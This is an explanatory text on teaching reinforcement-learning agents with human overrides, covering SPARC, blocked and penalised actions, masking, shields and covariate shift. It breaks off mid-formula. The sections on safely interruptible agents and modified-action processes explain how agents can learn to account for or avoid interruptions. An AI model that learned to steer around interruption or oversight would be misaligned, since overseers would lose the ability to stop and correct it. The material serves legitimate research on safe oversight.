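Teaching times fell as people gained practice, but for different reasons in the two systems.

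| Median teaching time in minutes | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning, used first | 16.3 | 7.44 | 6.17 |
| SPARC, used first | 8.97 | 3.57 | 2.49 |
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning, used second | 9.36 | 5.18 | 3.01 |
| SPARC, used second | 3.97 | 2.45 | 1.53 |

People became quicker with both methods. Sophie still baked as well as before with SPARC, but scores stayed low with Interactive Reinforcement Learning, and the researchers suspect that people using it had lost motivation. At least half of those who used Interactive Reinforcement Learning second stopped their last session after about three minutes, while the expert needed 4.5 minutes on average to finish. The times therefore understate how long it takes to teach Sophie by reward, and some of the low scores may come from people who had given up.

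Participants rated their workload after finishing with each system, on a scale that appears to run up to 20 instead of the usual 100. Those who began with Interactive Reinforcement Learning gave it an average of 12.9, while those who began with SPARC gave it 8.95. After the switch, SPARC averaged 7.44 and Interactive Reinforcement Learning 13.9. Two of the six scales in the average are performance and frustration, so a person whose robot cannot bake a cake will report a higher workload even if the teaching was easy. This probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, because those two scales would each have to differ by about 12 points to produce the whole gap between 12.9 and 8.95.

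At the end, 38 of the 40 participants said they preferred SPARC. Half of all participants gave reasons involving control, using words such as "command" or "what I want", although the question had not mentioned it. Several said that having only partial control had frustrated them. Ten people found Interactive Reinforcement Learning more natural, one because it was "more like real learning". The researchers conclude that teachers care more about results than about a natural way of teaching. SPARC was also the system that worked for most people, so these preferences cannot show how many would choose control over an equally successful alternative.

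### Why rewards worked so badly

The low success rate with Interactive Reinforcement Learning is surprising because people did very well in the original 2006 experiment. Senft and colleagues reported the original result as one failure among 13 people. Thomaz and Breazeal themselves reported that, of 18 people, 13 finished the task, one failed, and four had their sessions cut short by a software error. On either count, more than 90% of those who had the chance to finish succeeded. The 2006 participants could only send rewards, which gave them less control than the 2017 participants had, so a lack of control cannot explain why teaching by reward went so much worse in 2017.

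Senft and colleagues point to differences between the participants. The original group rated its experience with machine learning at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, while theirs rated its own at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. They add that many people did not reward correct actions consistently. They think this is why implicit rewards, which the program assigns to everything the teacher allows, tend to work better than explicit ones. This explanation is about rewards, and it would hold even if the teacher could not override anything.

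The difference in pay may also have contributed. Thomaz and Breazeal paid people between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked, while the later participants earned a standard hourly wage. People whose pay depends on the outcome have more reason to persist through a frustrating session.

The game also differed from the original, because Senft and colleagues did not have the source code and rebuilt the kitchen from the published description and the online version. The original program chose partly at random among the better actions. They did not have the settings for that choice, so they made Sophie always take the action with the highest entry, reasoning that a teacher's rewards and hints leave little need for exploration. To keep the comparison fair, they used the changed learning rule for both systems.

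This rule is much harder on a teacher who gives explicit rewards. Suppose Sophie correctly picks up the flour and the teacher does nothing. With SPARC, silence earns 0.25, and the entry rises from 0 to 0.075. With Interactive Reinforcement Learning, the only reward is the kitchen's own penalty of 0.04 per step, so the entry falls:

0 + 0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = −0.012

Every untried action in that state, still at 0, now ranks above the correct one, and a Sophie that always takes the highest entry will try something else next time. In the original game, later success could repair this. If the best entry in the next state had already risen to 0.3, ordinary Q-learning would give picking up the flour an entry of

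0 + 0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) ≈ 0.056

The researchers describe their results as a lower bound, because ordinary Q-learning would have helped Sophie. But it would have helped Interactive Reinforcement Learning more than SPARC, because SPARC gives a positive reward at every step and Sophie can learn from it without finishing the cake. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates SPARC's advantage in how well Sophie bakes alone. The expert's success shows that the rebuilt version could work, but only for someone who knew how much depended on each reward.

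### An experiment that would isolate control

The two systems gave teachers different information as well as different levels of control. Sophie's gaze shows its next action in SPARC, but only the closely ranked options in Interactive Reinforcement Learning. Full control requires showing the teacher the next action, but a system without overrides could show it too. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the original MIT Media Lab project, recommends using gaze to show an agent's intended actions.

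The difference in control was also smaller than the systems' names suggest. In the rebuilt version, a hint given when Sophie faced an object already made it perform the action involving that object. If hints had also covered places, and Sophie had announced its next action, a teacher using Interactive Reinforcement Learning could have replaced any action it proposed. Interactive Reinforcement Learning would then have differed from SPARC only in its explicit rewards and the undo response that goes with them.

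To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, a procedure known as *ablation*. Four new versions would be enough to test most of the causes.

| New version | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC with recorded corrections | Sophie carries out its proposal regardless, and the program credits 0.5 to the action the teacher clicked | whether it matters that the correction takes effect |
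| SPARC with explicit rewards | clicks still settle the action, but only the teacher's grades count as reward | whether automatic approval matters |
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning with automatic approval | every action the teacher does not punish earns 0.25 | whether rewards work better when silence counts as approval |
| Interactive Reinforcement Learning with announced actions | Sophie looks only at what it will use next | whether it helps to see the next action |

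The first version would be the most informative because only the executed action would differ from ordinary SPARC. Teachers would see the same kind of proposals, have the same two seconds and use the same clicks, and the program would apply the same rule to each click. This version would also need few changes to the program, because SPARC's modified rule uses only the current state. Ordinary Q-learning also requires the next state, so it could not learn from a correction that Sophie never carried out.

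If Sophie then baked as well on its own after the same amount of teaching, control would have made training safer, but the learning would have come from naming the right action. If Sophie did worse, control would have helped it learn too, perhaps by keeping it on the recipe long enough to receive corrections for the later steps. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with ordinary Q-learning to find out how much the changed rule had put the explicit rewards at a disadvantage.

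*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* reports tests in which steering the agent's choice of action worked better than altering its learning update, as it also did in Knox and Stone's experiments with TAMER. But such steering does not guarantee which action the agent takes, so the tests cannot show what a veto adds.

### Controlling and grading at once

The version of SPARC with explicit rewards would require teachers to do two jobs at once. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, studied how people cope with a similar demand. They were interested in devices such as artificial limbs, which have more joints than a user has clear signals to control them.

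In their task, a simulated humanoid robot bent and straightened its right elbow in a fixed rhythm, and a learning program had to make the left elbow match. The person wore an armband that measured electrical activity in the forearm muscles. They had to flex their wrist when the robot's right elbow bent and relax it when the elbow straightened. They could also press keys with the other hand to reward the program (+1) or punish it (−0.5).

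"Control" here is much weaker than an override. The program's description of its state included the muscle signal and the angle of the left elbow, and the program chose every movement. The person could signal what the right elbow was doing but could not make the left elbow move.

The program used an *actor-critic* method, which divides the learning between two parts. The actor draws each movement from a bell curve whose centre depends on the state. The critic predicts future reward, V(s), and after each movement calculates how far the result differed from its prediction:

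δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward r is the sum of the person's reward and the task's reward, which depends on how closely the elbows match. If δ is positive, the movement turned out better than expected, and the actor shifts the centre of its curve towards that movement. The experiment set γ to 0.9. If both predictions are 2 and the only reward is a key press worth +1, then δ = 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8.

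Thirteen people each completed three runs of about five minutes, in random order. In one run they gave only the muscle signal, in another they gave only feedback while the muscle signal was simulated, and in another they gave both. Mathewson and Pilarski found no significant difference in how closely the elbows matched by the end. Doing both tasks at once also did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's muscle signals or the number of times they pressed a key.

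Still, people tended to give less feedback when they also had to flex their wrist, and some got worse results. Several said it was difficult to concentrate on both. Key presses became rarer just after the right elbow changed position, when people were busy adjusting their wrist. These are trends and remarks from only 13 people. But a group that small is also too small to rule out a moderate effect, so the lack of significant differences is not strong evidence that the second job did not make teaching worse. The task was also easy enough for the program to learn in every condition, which left little room for differences between them.

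The same researchers' other reports are more favourable to the combination. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) found that adding feedback to the muscle signal may help. *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) showed that using both signals can improve performance on this kind of task. The researchers report that feedback helped significantly on a harder version of the task, which had a fixed penalty for any mismatch instead of one that grew with the error.

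A teacher who had to both command and grade Sophie would face a different kind of workload from that of the armband task. The armband task had two positions and a steady rhythm, while the kitchen has up to seven actions to choose from at a time and a new decision every few seconds. The armband experiment suggests that a kitchen version combining both jobs is feasible, but its designers would need to measure the workload of each version separately.

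### Replayed commands and unnoticed mistakes

Senft and colleagues raise the objection that SPARC may not need to learn at all in this task. Sophie's kitchen always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, so a program that recorded one successful series of commands and replayed it would bake a cake every time. The expert's sessions give this objection some support. They lasted 36 seconds on average, and letting 28 proposals pass would take 56 seconds, so the expert must have commanded many of the actions instead of waiting.

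The researchers reply that the table removes detours, copes with variations in the teaching, and lets Sophie continue from any point along the way. Suppose a teacher has Sophie pick up the spoon, changes their mind, has Sophie put it back and then commands it to pick up the flour. A recording would repeat the whole detour. In the table, the spoon's entry for the starting state is 0.15, and the command for the flour produces

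0 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0.15 − 0) ≈ 0.184

The flour now ranks first, so Sophie goes straight to it when acting alone.

A much simpler program that stored only the latest command for each state would also remove this detour, but the table handles a teacher's mistakes better. If the teacher has commanded the bowl once and allowed it once, the bowl's entry in the table is 0.214. One accidental click on the spoon in the same state raises the spoon's entry to only 0.198, so Sophie still proposes the bowl, whereas the simpler program would switch to the spoon. The benefit is modest, and it comes from counting approvals, without any reasoning about later rewards.

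The researchers also reply that, because Sophie announces its proposals, the teacher can let it continue for as long as they are right. Of the 40 participants, 15 let Sophie bake a whole cake without giving a single command before they started the test. This allowed them to check what Sophie had learned while they could still correct it. A recording could also run without help, but it would be useless in a setting that does not repeat itself, such as the tutoring of children in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, where the same team later tested SPARC.

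The tally protects Sophie from the teacher's slips, but it also preserves Sophie's own mistakes. If the teacher looks away for two seconds, a wrong proposal goes ahead and earns 0.25, just as a right one would. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that silence can mean approval, a slow reaction or a wish not to interact. They argue that treating it as approval can still work because the teacher can correct the robot afterwards.

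With the constants assumed earlier, the number of commands needed to correct a mistake depends on how often the teacher has missed it in the same state. After one or two misses, one command puts the right action first. After three, it takes two. If the teacher has missed the mistake so often that the wrong action's entry has reached its limit of 1, the teacher has to command the right action on five separate visits to that state before Sophie proposes it.

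Mistakes can also reinforce each other. If Sophie walks left and then right, and the teacher lets both moves pass, Sophie ends up where it started, with a higher entry for each move. It will then propose the same two moves again, and their entries rise each time the teacher allows them. Senft and colleagues observed such loops and found that the teacher had to step in and guide Sophie out. A teacher using Interactive Reinforcement Learning could at least punish the useless moves, but SPARC offers no way to do this, since a command raises the entry for the action the teacher wants and leaves the entry for the rejected one unchanged.

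## What an agent learns from actions the teacher blocks or replaces

When a teacher overrides an action, the learning program needs a rule for which action to credit and what reward to assign. SPARC credits the teacher's command and doesn't change the entry for the rejected proposal. Other programs credit or punish the proposal. The rule doesn't affect which action is carried out while the teacher is watching, but it can determine whether the agent acts safely without the teacher.

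### A teacher at a ledge

Suppose a robot at a ledge can step left or right. A step left sends it over the edge and brings a reward of −10. A step right takes it to its goal and brings +8. Either step ends the attempt, so there are no later rewards to count, and the Q-learning update shrinks to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

A teacher watches every attempt and replaces every left step with a right step. The robot sometimes explores, so it proposes both steps during training, but it never falls.

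Suppose the program credits the executed action, both entries start at 0 and α is 0.5. The entry for right rises to 4, then 6, then 7, and approaches 8. The entry for left stays at 0 because the robot never steps left. Without the teacher, the robot steps right because that entry is higher. It is safe, although it has learned nothing about the drop. If it still took one step in ten at random, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of going over the edge on its first attempt without the teacher.

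Suppose both entries start at 10, as a designer might choose to encourage exploration. The entry for right falls to 9, then 8.5, and approaches 8, while left stays at 10. The robot therefore proposes left at almost every attempt, and the teacher corrects it every time. However long the training lasts, the robot steps off the ledge as soon as the teacher leaves. That fall lowers the entry for left from 10 to 0, so the robot chooses right from then on. With α = 0.05, this change would take three falls.

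The program could instead credit the proposed action with whatever reward followed. If the robot proposes left and the teacher moves it right, the program credits left with the 8 points. The entries for left and right then both approach 8, and a robot that picks at random between equal entries has an even chance of falling the first time it acts alone.

A program can also replace the reward for an overridden proposal with a penalty of −10. The entry for left then approaches −10, and the robot learns that left is bad without falling. The size of the penalty hardly matters here, because right would rank first with any value below 8.

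| What the program credits | Starting values | Left approaches | Right approaches | The robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| executed action | 0 | 0 | 8 | steps right |
| executed action | 10 | 10 | 8 | falls |
| proposed action, with the reward that followed | 0 | 8 | 8 | falls half the time at first |
| proposed action, with a penalty of −10 | 0 | −10 | 8 | steps right |

### Learning as if nobody will interfere

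In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could repeatedly stop an agent during training without distorting what it learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. This lowers the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so sorting now looks better, although the owner never changed the task. Their goal was a *safely interruptible* agent, one that eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again.

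Standard Q-learning comes close to learning as if the teacher never intervened. If the program credits the executed action, the update is correct whoever chose that action, and the term γ max Q(s′, a′) is the same whether or not the teacher is about to override the agent in the new state. So the teacher affects which table entries the program updates and how often, but not the values they approach. If the program updates every entry often enough, the table converges to the values for a world without overrides, and the agent's policy becomes optimal for that world.

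In ordinary Sarsa, if the teacher forces the agent's next action, the update uses the forced action's estimated value. The value of reaching a state therefore reflects the overrides likely to happen there.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example, described here as two rooms, to prove that this can change the agent's final policy. In room A the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to room B. In room B it can earn 1 per step, unless an interruption sends it back to A with no reward. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, going to B and staying there is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in A is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions occur on half the steps in B, always heading for B is worth only 1.6. Q-learning still values going to B at 2 and goes there, while Sarsa learns to stay in A.

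*Safe Sarsa* makes a small repair by drawing the next action for the update from the agent's own policy, even if the teacher has just forced a different one.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any process that comes between proposal and execution. They add one function to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem:

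P(a | π, s)

This function gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without interference, it equals the policy's probability for a. At the ledge, the teacher makes P(right) equal to 1 whatever the policy. The function can also describe a worn motor, or a check of the whole policy before the agent may act. A Markov decision process with this function added is called a modified-action Markov decision process.

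Their results show that whether an algorithm like Sarsa learns about overrides depends on whether the next action in its update is drawn from the agent's policy or is the action the agent was made to take. The common explanation is that Q-learning ignores overrides because it is off-policy, while Sarsa does not because it is on-policy. But their "virtual Sarsa", which uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy and still converges to the values for a world without overrides. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call "empirical Sarsa", accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, and in some problems it has no stable solution to converge to. Methods that score a whole policy by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, take every override into account.

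Ignoring modifications is right only if they will end. In one test game, an agent walking to a goal can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, after which random actions often replace the ones it chooses. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink because they estimated the value of the rest of the walk as if the agent would stay in control. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid the whisky. A designer therefore has to decide whether an override is a temporary teaching aid or a lasting part of the world. If the program credits the proposed action, it in effect treats the teacher as part of the world, so an entry of 8 for stepping left is correct only while the teacher stays.

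### Why the guarantee requires some falls

At the ledge the agent never executes left, so it doesn't meet the convergence proofs' requirement that it try every action infinitely often, and the entry for left keeps whatever value the designer gave it. Exploring at random doesn't help, because the teacher replaces left with right every time the agent proposes it. Langlois and Everitt point out that, for this reason, no general exploration rule can guarantee enough coverage once something modifies the agent's actions.

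Orseau and Armstrong get around the problem with a stop button that does not always work. When a person presses it, the agent complies with a probability that starts low and rises towards 1. In one version of their scheme, with its two constants set to 1, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and obeys the button with probability 1 − 1/√n. At the ledge, half of all exploratory steps go left, so the chance that one of them gets past the button is

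½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n)

These chances shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the robot steps left infinitely often and the entry for left converges to −10. On average, the robot falls this way about 2.6 times in the first 100 visits and 4.9 times in the first 10,000.

Allowing some interruptions to fail is reasonable if a failure wastes a few seconds. A teacher who must prevent every fall cannot allow this, and so loses the guarantee. The agent's behaviour when alone then depends on its starting values, any penalty for rejected proposals, and how the program generalises from other situations.

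A frozen entry can also mislead the agent elsewhere. Suppose a corridor leads to the ledge, γ is 0.9, and the entry for left is stuck at 10. Q-learning values the last step of the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9, although the goal beyond the ledge makes it worth only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If another door offered an immediate reward of 8, the robot would wrongly walk past it. Taking the maximum only over actions the teacher allows would correct the choice of door, but the entry for left would still be 10 once the teacher was gone. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses a restriction of this kind in a Q-learning controller for a hypersonic vehicle, to stop optimistic values from spreading through infeasible actions.

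A program that has to learn which actions to forbid faces the same conflict. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions, adapts as the agent collects data. Some of those data have to come from actions the shield currently blocks, so the agent gives up some safety to learn more about the danger.

### Blocking against punishing in three Atari games

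The ledge example suggests a simple method, which is to block the dangerous action and penalise the agent for proposing it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this method on neural-network agents learning to play Atari games. They called an action catastrophic if the person in charge would not accept it even at the start of training, and they picked one kind of catastrophe for each game.

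| Game | Catastrophe | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | the paddle moved up |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | the same action without firing |
| Road Runner | the character dies on the first level | the agent had to choose again |

In each case the overseer could avert the catastrophe with a single well-timed action and needed no skill at the game. This made the test easier than many real tasks, in which the decisive mistake comes long before the accident.

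A new agent first played for about four and a half hours at reduced speed while an overseer watched every frame. Two of the researchers served as overseers. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. The software recorded every situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers then trained a second neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict the overseer's decisions, and set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then replaced the overseer while the agent played for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

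For comparison, other agents received the penalties without the blocking after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward possible in a game, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty that large was impossible. The two groups differed mainly in whether the override took effect. The kitchen experiment with SPARC lacked this comparison.

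Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Those with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate on the first level fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Penalties alone also prevented most catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any game.

The blocked agents also seemed to improve faster and earned much more reward. This is some of the best evidence that an override can help an agent learn as well as keep it safe. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the unblocked Road Runner agents went through periods of dying quickly and repeatedly, and each death brought a huge penalty.

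The Pong Blocker worked equally well with other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Road Runner Blocker was less reliable. An early version let the death rate climb to 0.002 per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version let through a twentieth as many deaths. Some learners adapt to the person or Blocker that supervises them, so a low accident rate early in training may not last.

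### The agent that kept trying

Although the blocked Pong agent was penalized each time it proposed the forbidden move, it learned to avoid the move only most of the time and never stopped proposing it altogether. *Trial without Error* tested two possible causes. The agent normally picks actions at random according to its policy's probabilities, so some attempts could be chance. Continued learning could also be undoing what the agent had learned about the move. The researchers removed the randomness, the learning, or both, and counted attempts at the forbidden move per episode.

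| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| at random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The first figure is about one attempt in every 83 episodes. Removing the randomness while learning continued did not reduce the attempts. Switching off learning reduced them, and removing both eliminated them. The researchers conclude that the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new data.

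In a Q table, an entry of −10 for stepping left stays at −10 whatever the agent learns elsewhere, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every situation. Once an agent playing Pong rarely proposes the forbidden move, nearly all its updates come from ordinary play, and these can change what the network does near the bottom of the screen. The agent then proposes the move again, receives a penalty and relearns to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

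These attempts did no harm while the Blocker was running, but without it each would have been a catastrophe, as happened with the agents that received only penalties. So full control made training safe and probably improved the agent's play, but it did not produce an agent that was safe on its own. The researchers never planned to remove the Blocker, and their design only makes sense if it stays. Another option would be to freeze the policy at the end of training, since the frozen agent that always took its most probable action made no such attempts, but the agent would then stop adapting.

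### What each example of a mistake costs

A Blocker needs examples of catastrophic proposals, and a person has to watch until the agent makes them. *Trial without Error* gives a formula for the time this takes:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

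0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio was low because a new agent blundered often. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent as careful as that, the cost would have been

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 111 days

That is 111 days of nonstop work, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a program to keep a paddle away from the bottom of a screen. Each example would take about 22 hours to collect, compared with a little over two minutes for the beginner. The method would still be impractical if people judged frames faster. The researchers estimate that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the total would be almost 14 days.

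The formula implies that an agent that learns quickly can make its teacher's job longer, because the agent stops making mistakes before the Blocker has seen enough of them. In *Space Invaders*, an agent that had been stopped from shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it and rarely came near the other two. The researchers estimated that a person would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect examples there, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. They also suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where deadly ledges are spread over many rooms, the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, which would take a person more than a year to watch.

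The estimate assumes that a person looks at every frame and that the Blocker learns only from these labels. A Blocker that needed only 12 examples would cut the time to a tenth. Newer systems might need fewer examples than the small networks of 2017, but a careful agent would still make mistakes just as rarely.

### When a program does the blocking

In most recent research on overrides, a program rather than a person decides what is safe. The program can check every action over many training runs, which would tire a person, so researchers can compare different ways of assigning credit when an action is overridden.

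*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to override an agent. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never proposes one. The paper also lists four ways to learn from an override. Three match the rules tried at the ledge: crediting the proposed action with the reward that followed, crediting it with that reward and a penalty, or crediting the executed action. The fourth learns from both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

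They tested these approaches on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. On the drone task, crediting the proposal and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. It also did better than the average agent trained without a safeguard. Crediting the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped under projection but worsened performance under replacement.

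The last result seems to contradict the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which advises that the part of the program that estimates values should learn from the executed action, "not only the proposed unsafe action". The difference may arise because some of the algorithms were on-policy, meaning they are designed to learn from actions their own policy chose, and because the replacement was chosen at random from the safe actions. A random action is a poor example to learn from, whereas a teacher who replaces left with right is giving a good one. The experiment therefore strongly supports penalising the proposed action, but is only weak evidence against learning from a teacher's corrections. Reward was also measured with the safeguard on. The lower intervention rate suggests that the agents would have acted more safely on their own, but the researchers did not test this.

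Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why a penalty helps when actions vary continuously. Suppose a car may turn its wheel by at most 0.3. Proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.3 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no way to tell that 0.5 was closer to acceptable. They call this *action aliasing*. It is a continuous version of the ledge on which left and right both end up at 8. A penalty based on the squared size of the correction restores the difference:

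penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, the two proposals cost 0.04 and 0.36, and the agent can learn to steer less sharply.

They tested penalties on four simulated tasks. With one of their two algorithms, the penalty clearly improved performance on a pendulum and a drone, slightly improved the control of a heating system, and slightly worsened a navigation task. In the navigation task, the best route ran close to the obstacles, so a penalty for approaching the limit also discouraged good moves. Too large a penalty could also spoil learning on the pendulum. A teacher who penalises every rejected proposal risks discouraging the best action when it lies close to a forbidden one.

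Another remedy in the same study builds the safeguard into the policy, so that the program can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. With suitable additions, this matched or beat the penalty method for one type of algorithm, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. It also requires a safeguard that consists of equations the program can differentiate. The program can't differentiate a teacher's judgement, so it has to treat a human's overrides as part of the environment.

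Blocking can also reduce performance when the program is more cautious than necessary. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that replacing actions at the last moment keeps a system safe but can force it into a poor policy, and can make it oscillate at the edge of the safe region. The agent keeps moving towards the limit and the shield keeps moving it back. *RECREG* (2026) describes training a second policy, solely for safety, to take over when the first proposes something too risky. As this backup gets better at getting out of dangerous situations, the program can allow the first policy more actions, and unnecessary overrides become rarer. A human teacher could similarly let a robot go closer to the ledge as their own reactions improve.

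### What a mask hides from the agent

Masking keeps the most mistakes out of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action and gives the agent a list of permitted ones at each step. In one test world, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The tool's creators argue that the mask lets the agent concentrate on the task, because it does not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture. But an agent trained this way may not know how to avoid capture once the mask is removed.

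*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows why blocking an action can keep an agent from learning about it. A neural-network policy typically gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 25%. A mask replaces the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero and the other three rise to 33%. The learning update for the forbidden action's score also becomes zero, so the agent learns nothing about that action in that state, whatever happens next, just as the robot at the ledge learned nothing about stepping left.

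In one experiment, agents trained to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, where an action is invalid if, for example, it commands a unit that doesn't exist. With a mask that blocked invalid actions, agents scored 40 on maps of every size. With penalties for invalid actions instead, they matched this only on the smallest map and only when the penalty was 0.01. A penalty of 1 on the same map taught them to stop choosing invalid units, but they harvested nothing. On the larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average score above 1. Random exploration on the largest map picks a usable unit only twice in 576 tries, so the agents hardly ever found a reward.

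The masked agents then played without the mask. Their scores fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On one of the large maps, agents made about 165 invalid choices in a game of at most 200 steps. These mistakes only wasted time, but a robot near a ledge might fall the first time it made one.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The best masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Even in a simple corridor game that every method had solved, masked agents' scores fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3 without the mask. The network represented situations in which an action was possible much like those in which it was not, because nothing in training had required the agent to tell them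 apart.

Training without a mask causes a different problem. In Craftax the agent has to take a staircase to reach deeper levels, but the action "descend" works only on the stairs. Everywhere else it fails, and each failure lowers its probability. Because the network shares parameters across situations, the probability on the stairs falls as well, before the agent has ever reached them. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, it can be no higher than

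e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update that pushes the action down. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 0.023, and K = 5.5 is enough to bring it below 0.0001. It fell that far within 50 million frames in the experiment and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million.

In the same way, a robot whose teacher penalises every step left at the ledge might become reluctant to step left in a corridor where left is the way out. The effect of penalties faded in Pong as the network learned other things, while in Craftax the effect of failures spread to a place where the action was needed. Both problems come from sharing parameters across states, so the Q table in the ledge example, which stores each value separately, has neither.

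To solve this, Zabounidis and colleagues keep the mask during training but also train the network to predict whether the mask allows each action. After training, the agent uses its own predictions as a mask. Their Craftax agent scored 43.2 without the true mask, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without one. With the true mask it scored 48.8, better than the ordinary masked agent, so learning what the mask forbids also seems to help with the task.

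In effect, this agent has its own Blocker. But for every situation it trained on, the game provided labels showing which of the 43 actions were possible. A teacher who vetoes one proposal at a time gives a single label per step, and only for situations the agent reaches.

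## Situations the agent never meets while the teacher is in control

A teacher who steers an agent through a task decides which situations it experiences as well as which actions it takes. If the owner of the dishwasher robot guides every glass smoothly into the top rack, the robot sees hundreds of glasses placed correctly and none wedged against a plate. When it works alone, it will sooner or later make a small error and wedge one, and then have to act in a situation it never met in training. It lacks experience of whole situations, not just of a single action like the robot at the ledge. Researchers call the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets by itself *covariate shift*.

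The problem is clearest in *behaviour cloning*, where a program records the teacher's action in each situation and a supervised-learning algorithm fits a policy to the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. A simple program learned to predict a person's steering from the screen image. Recording more laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that jumped well before each obstacle. Its imitator often got stuck right up against an obstacle, because it had no example of a jump from so close.

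### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits. It has T chances to make a first mistake. That mistake may put it somewhere unfamiliar, where all the remaining steps, at most T of them, can go wrong too. The imitator's total cost can therefore exceed the teacher's by as much as

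εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10, a tenth of the highest possible cost, even though the imitator is right 99.9% of the time on the teacher's path. If the task were twice as long, the limit would be 40.

Now suppose that ε is the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues prove that the limit is then

uTε

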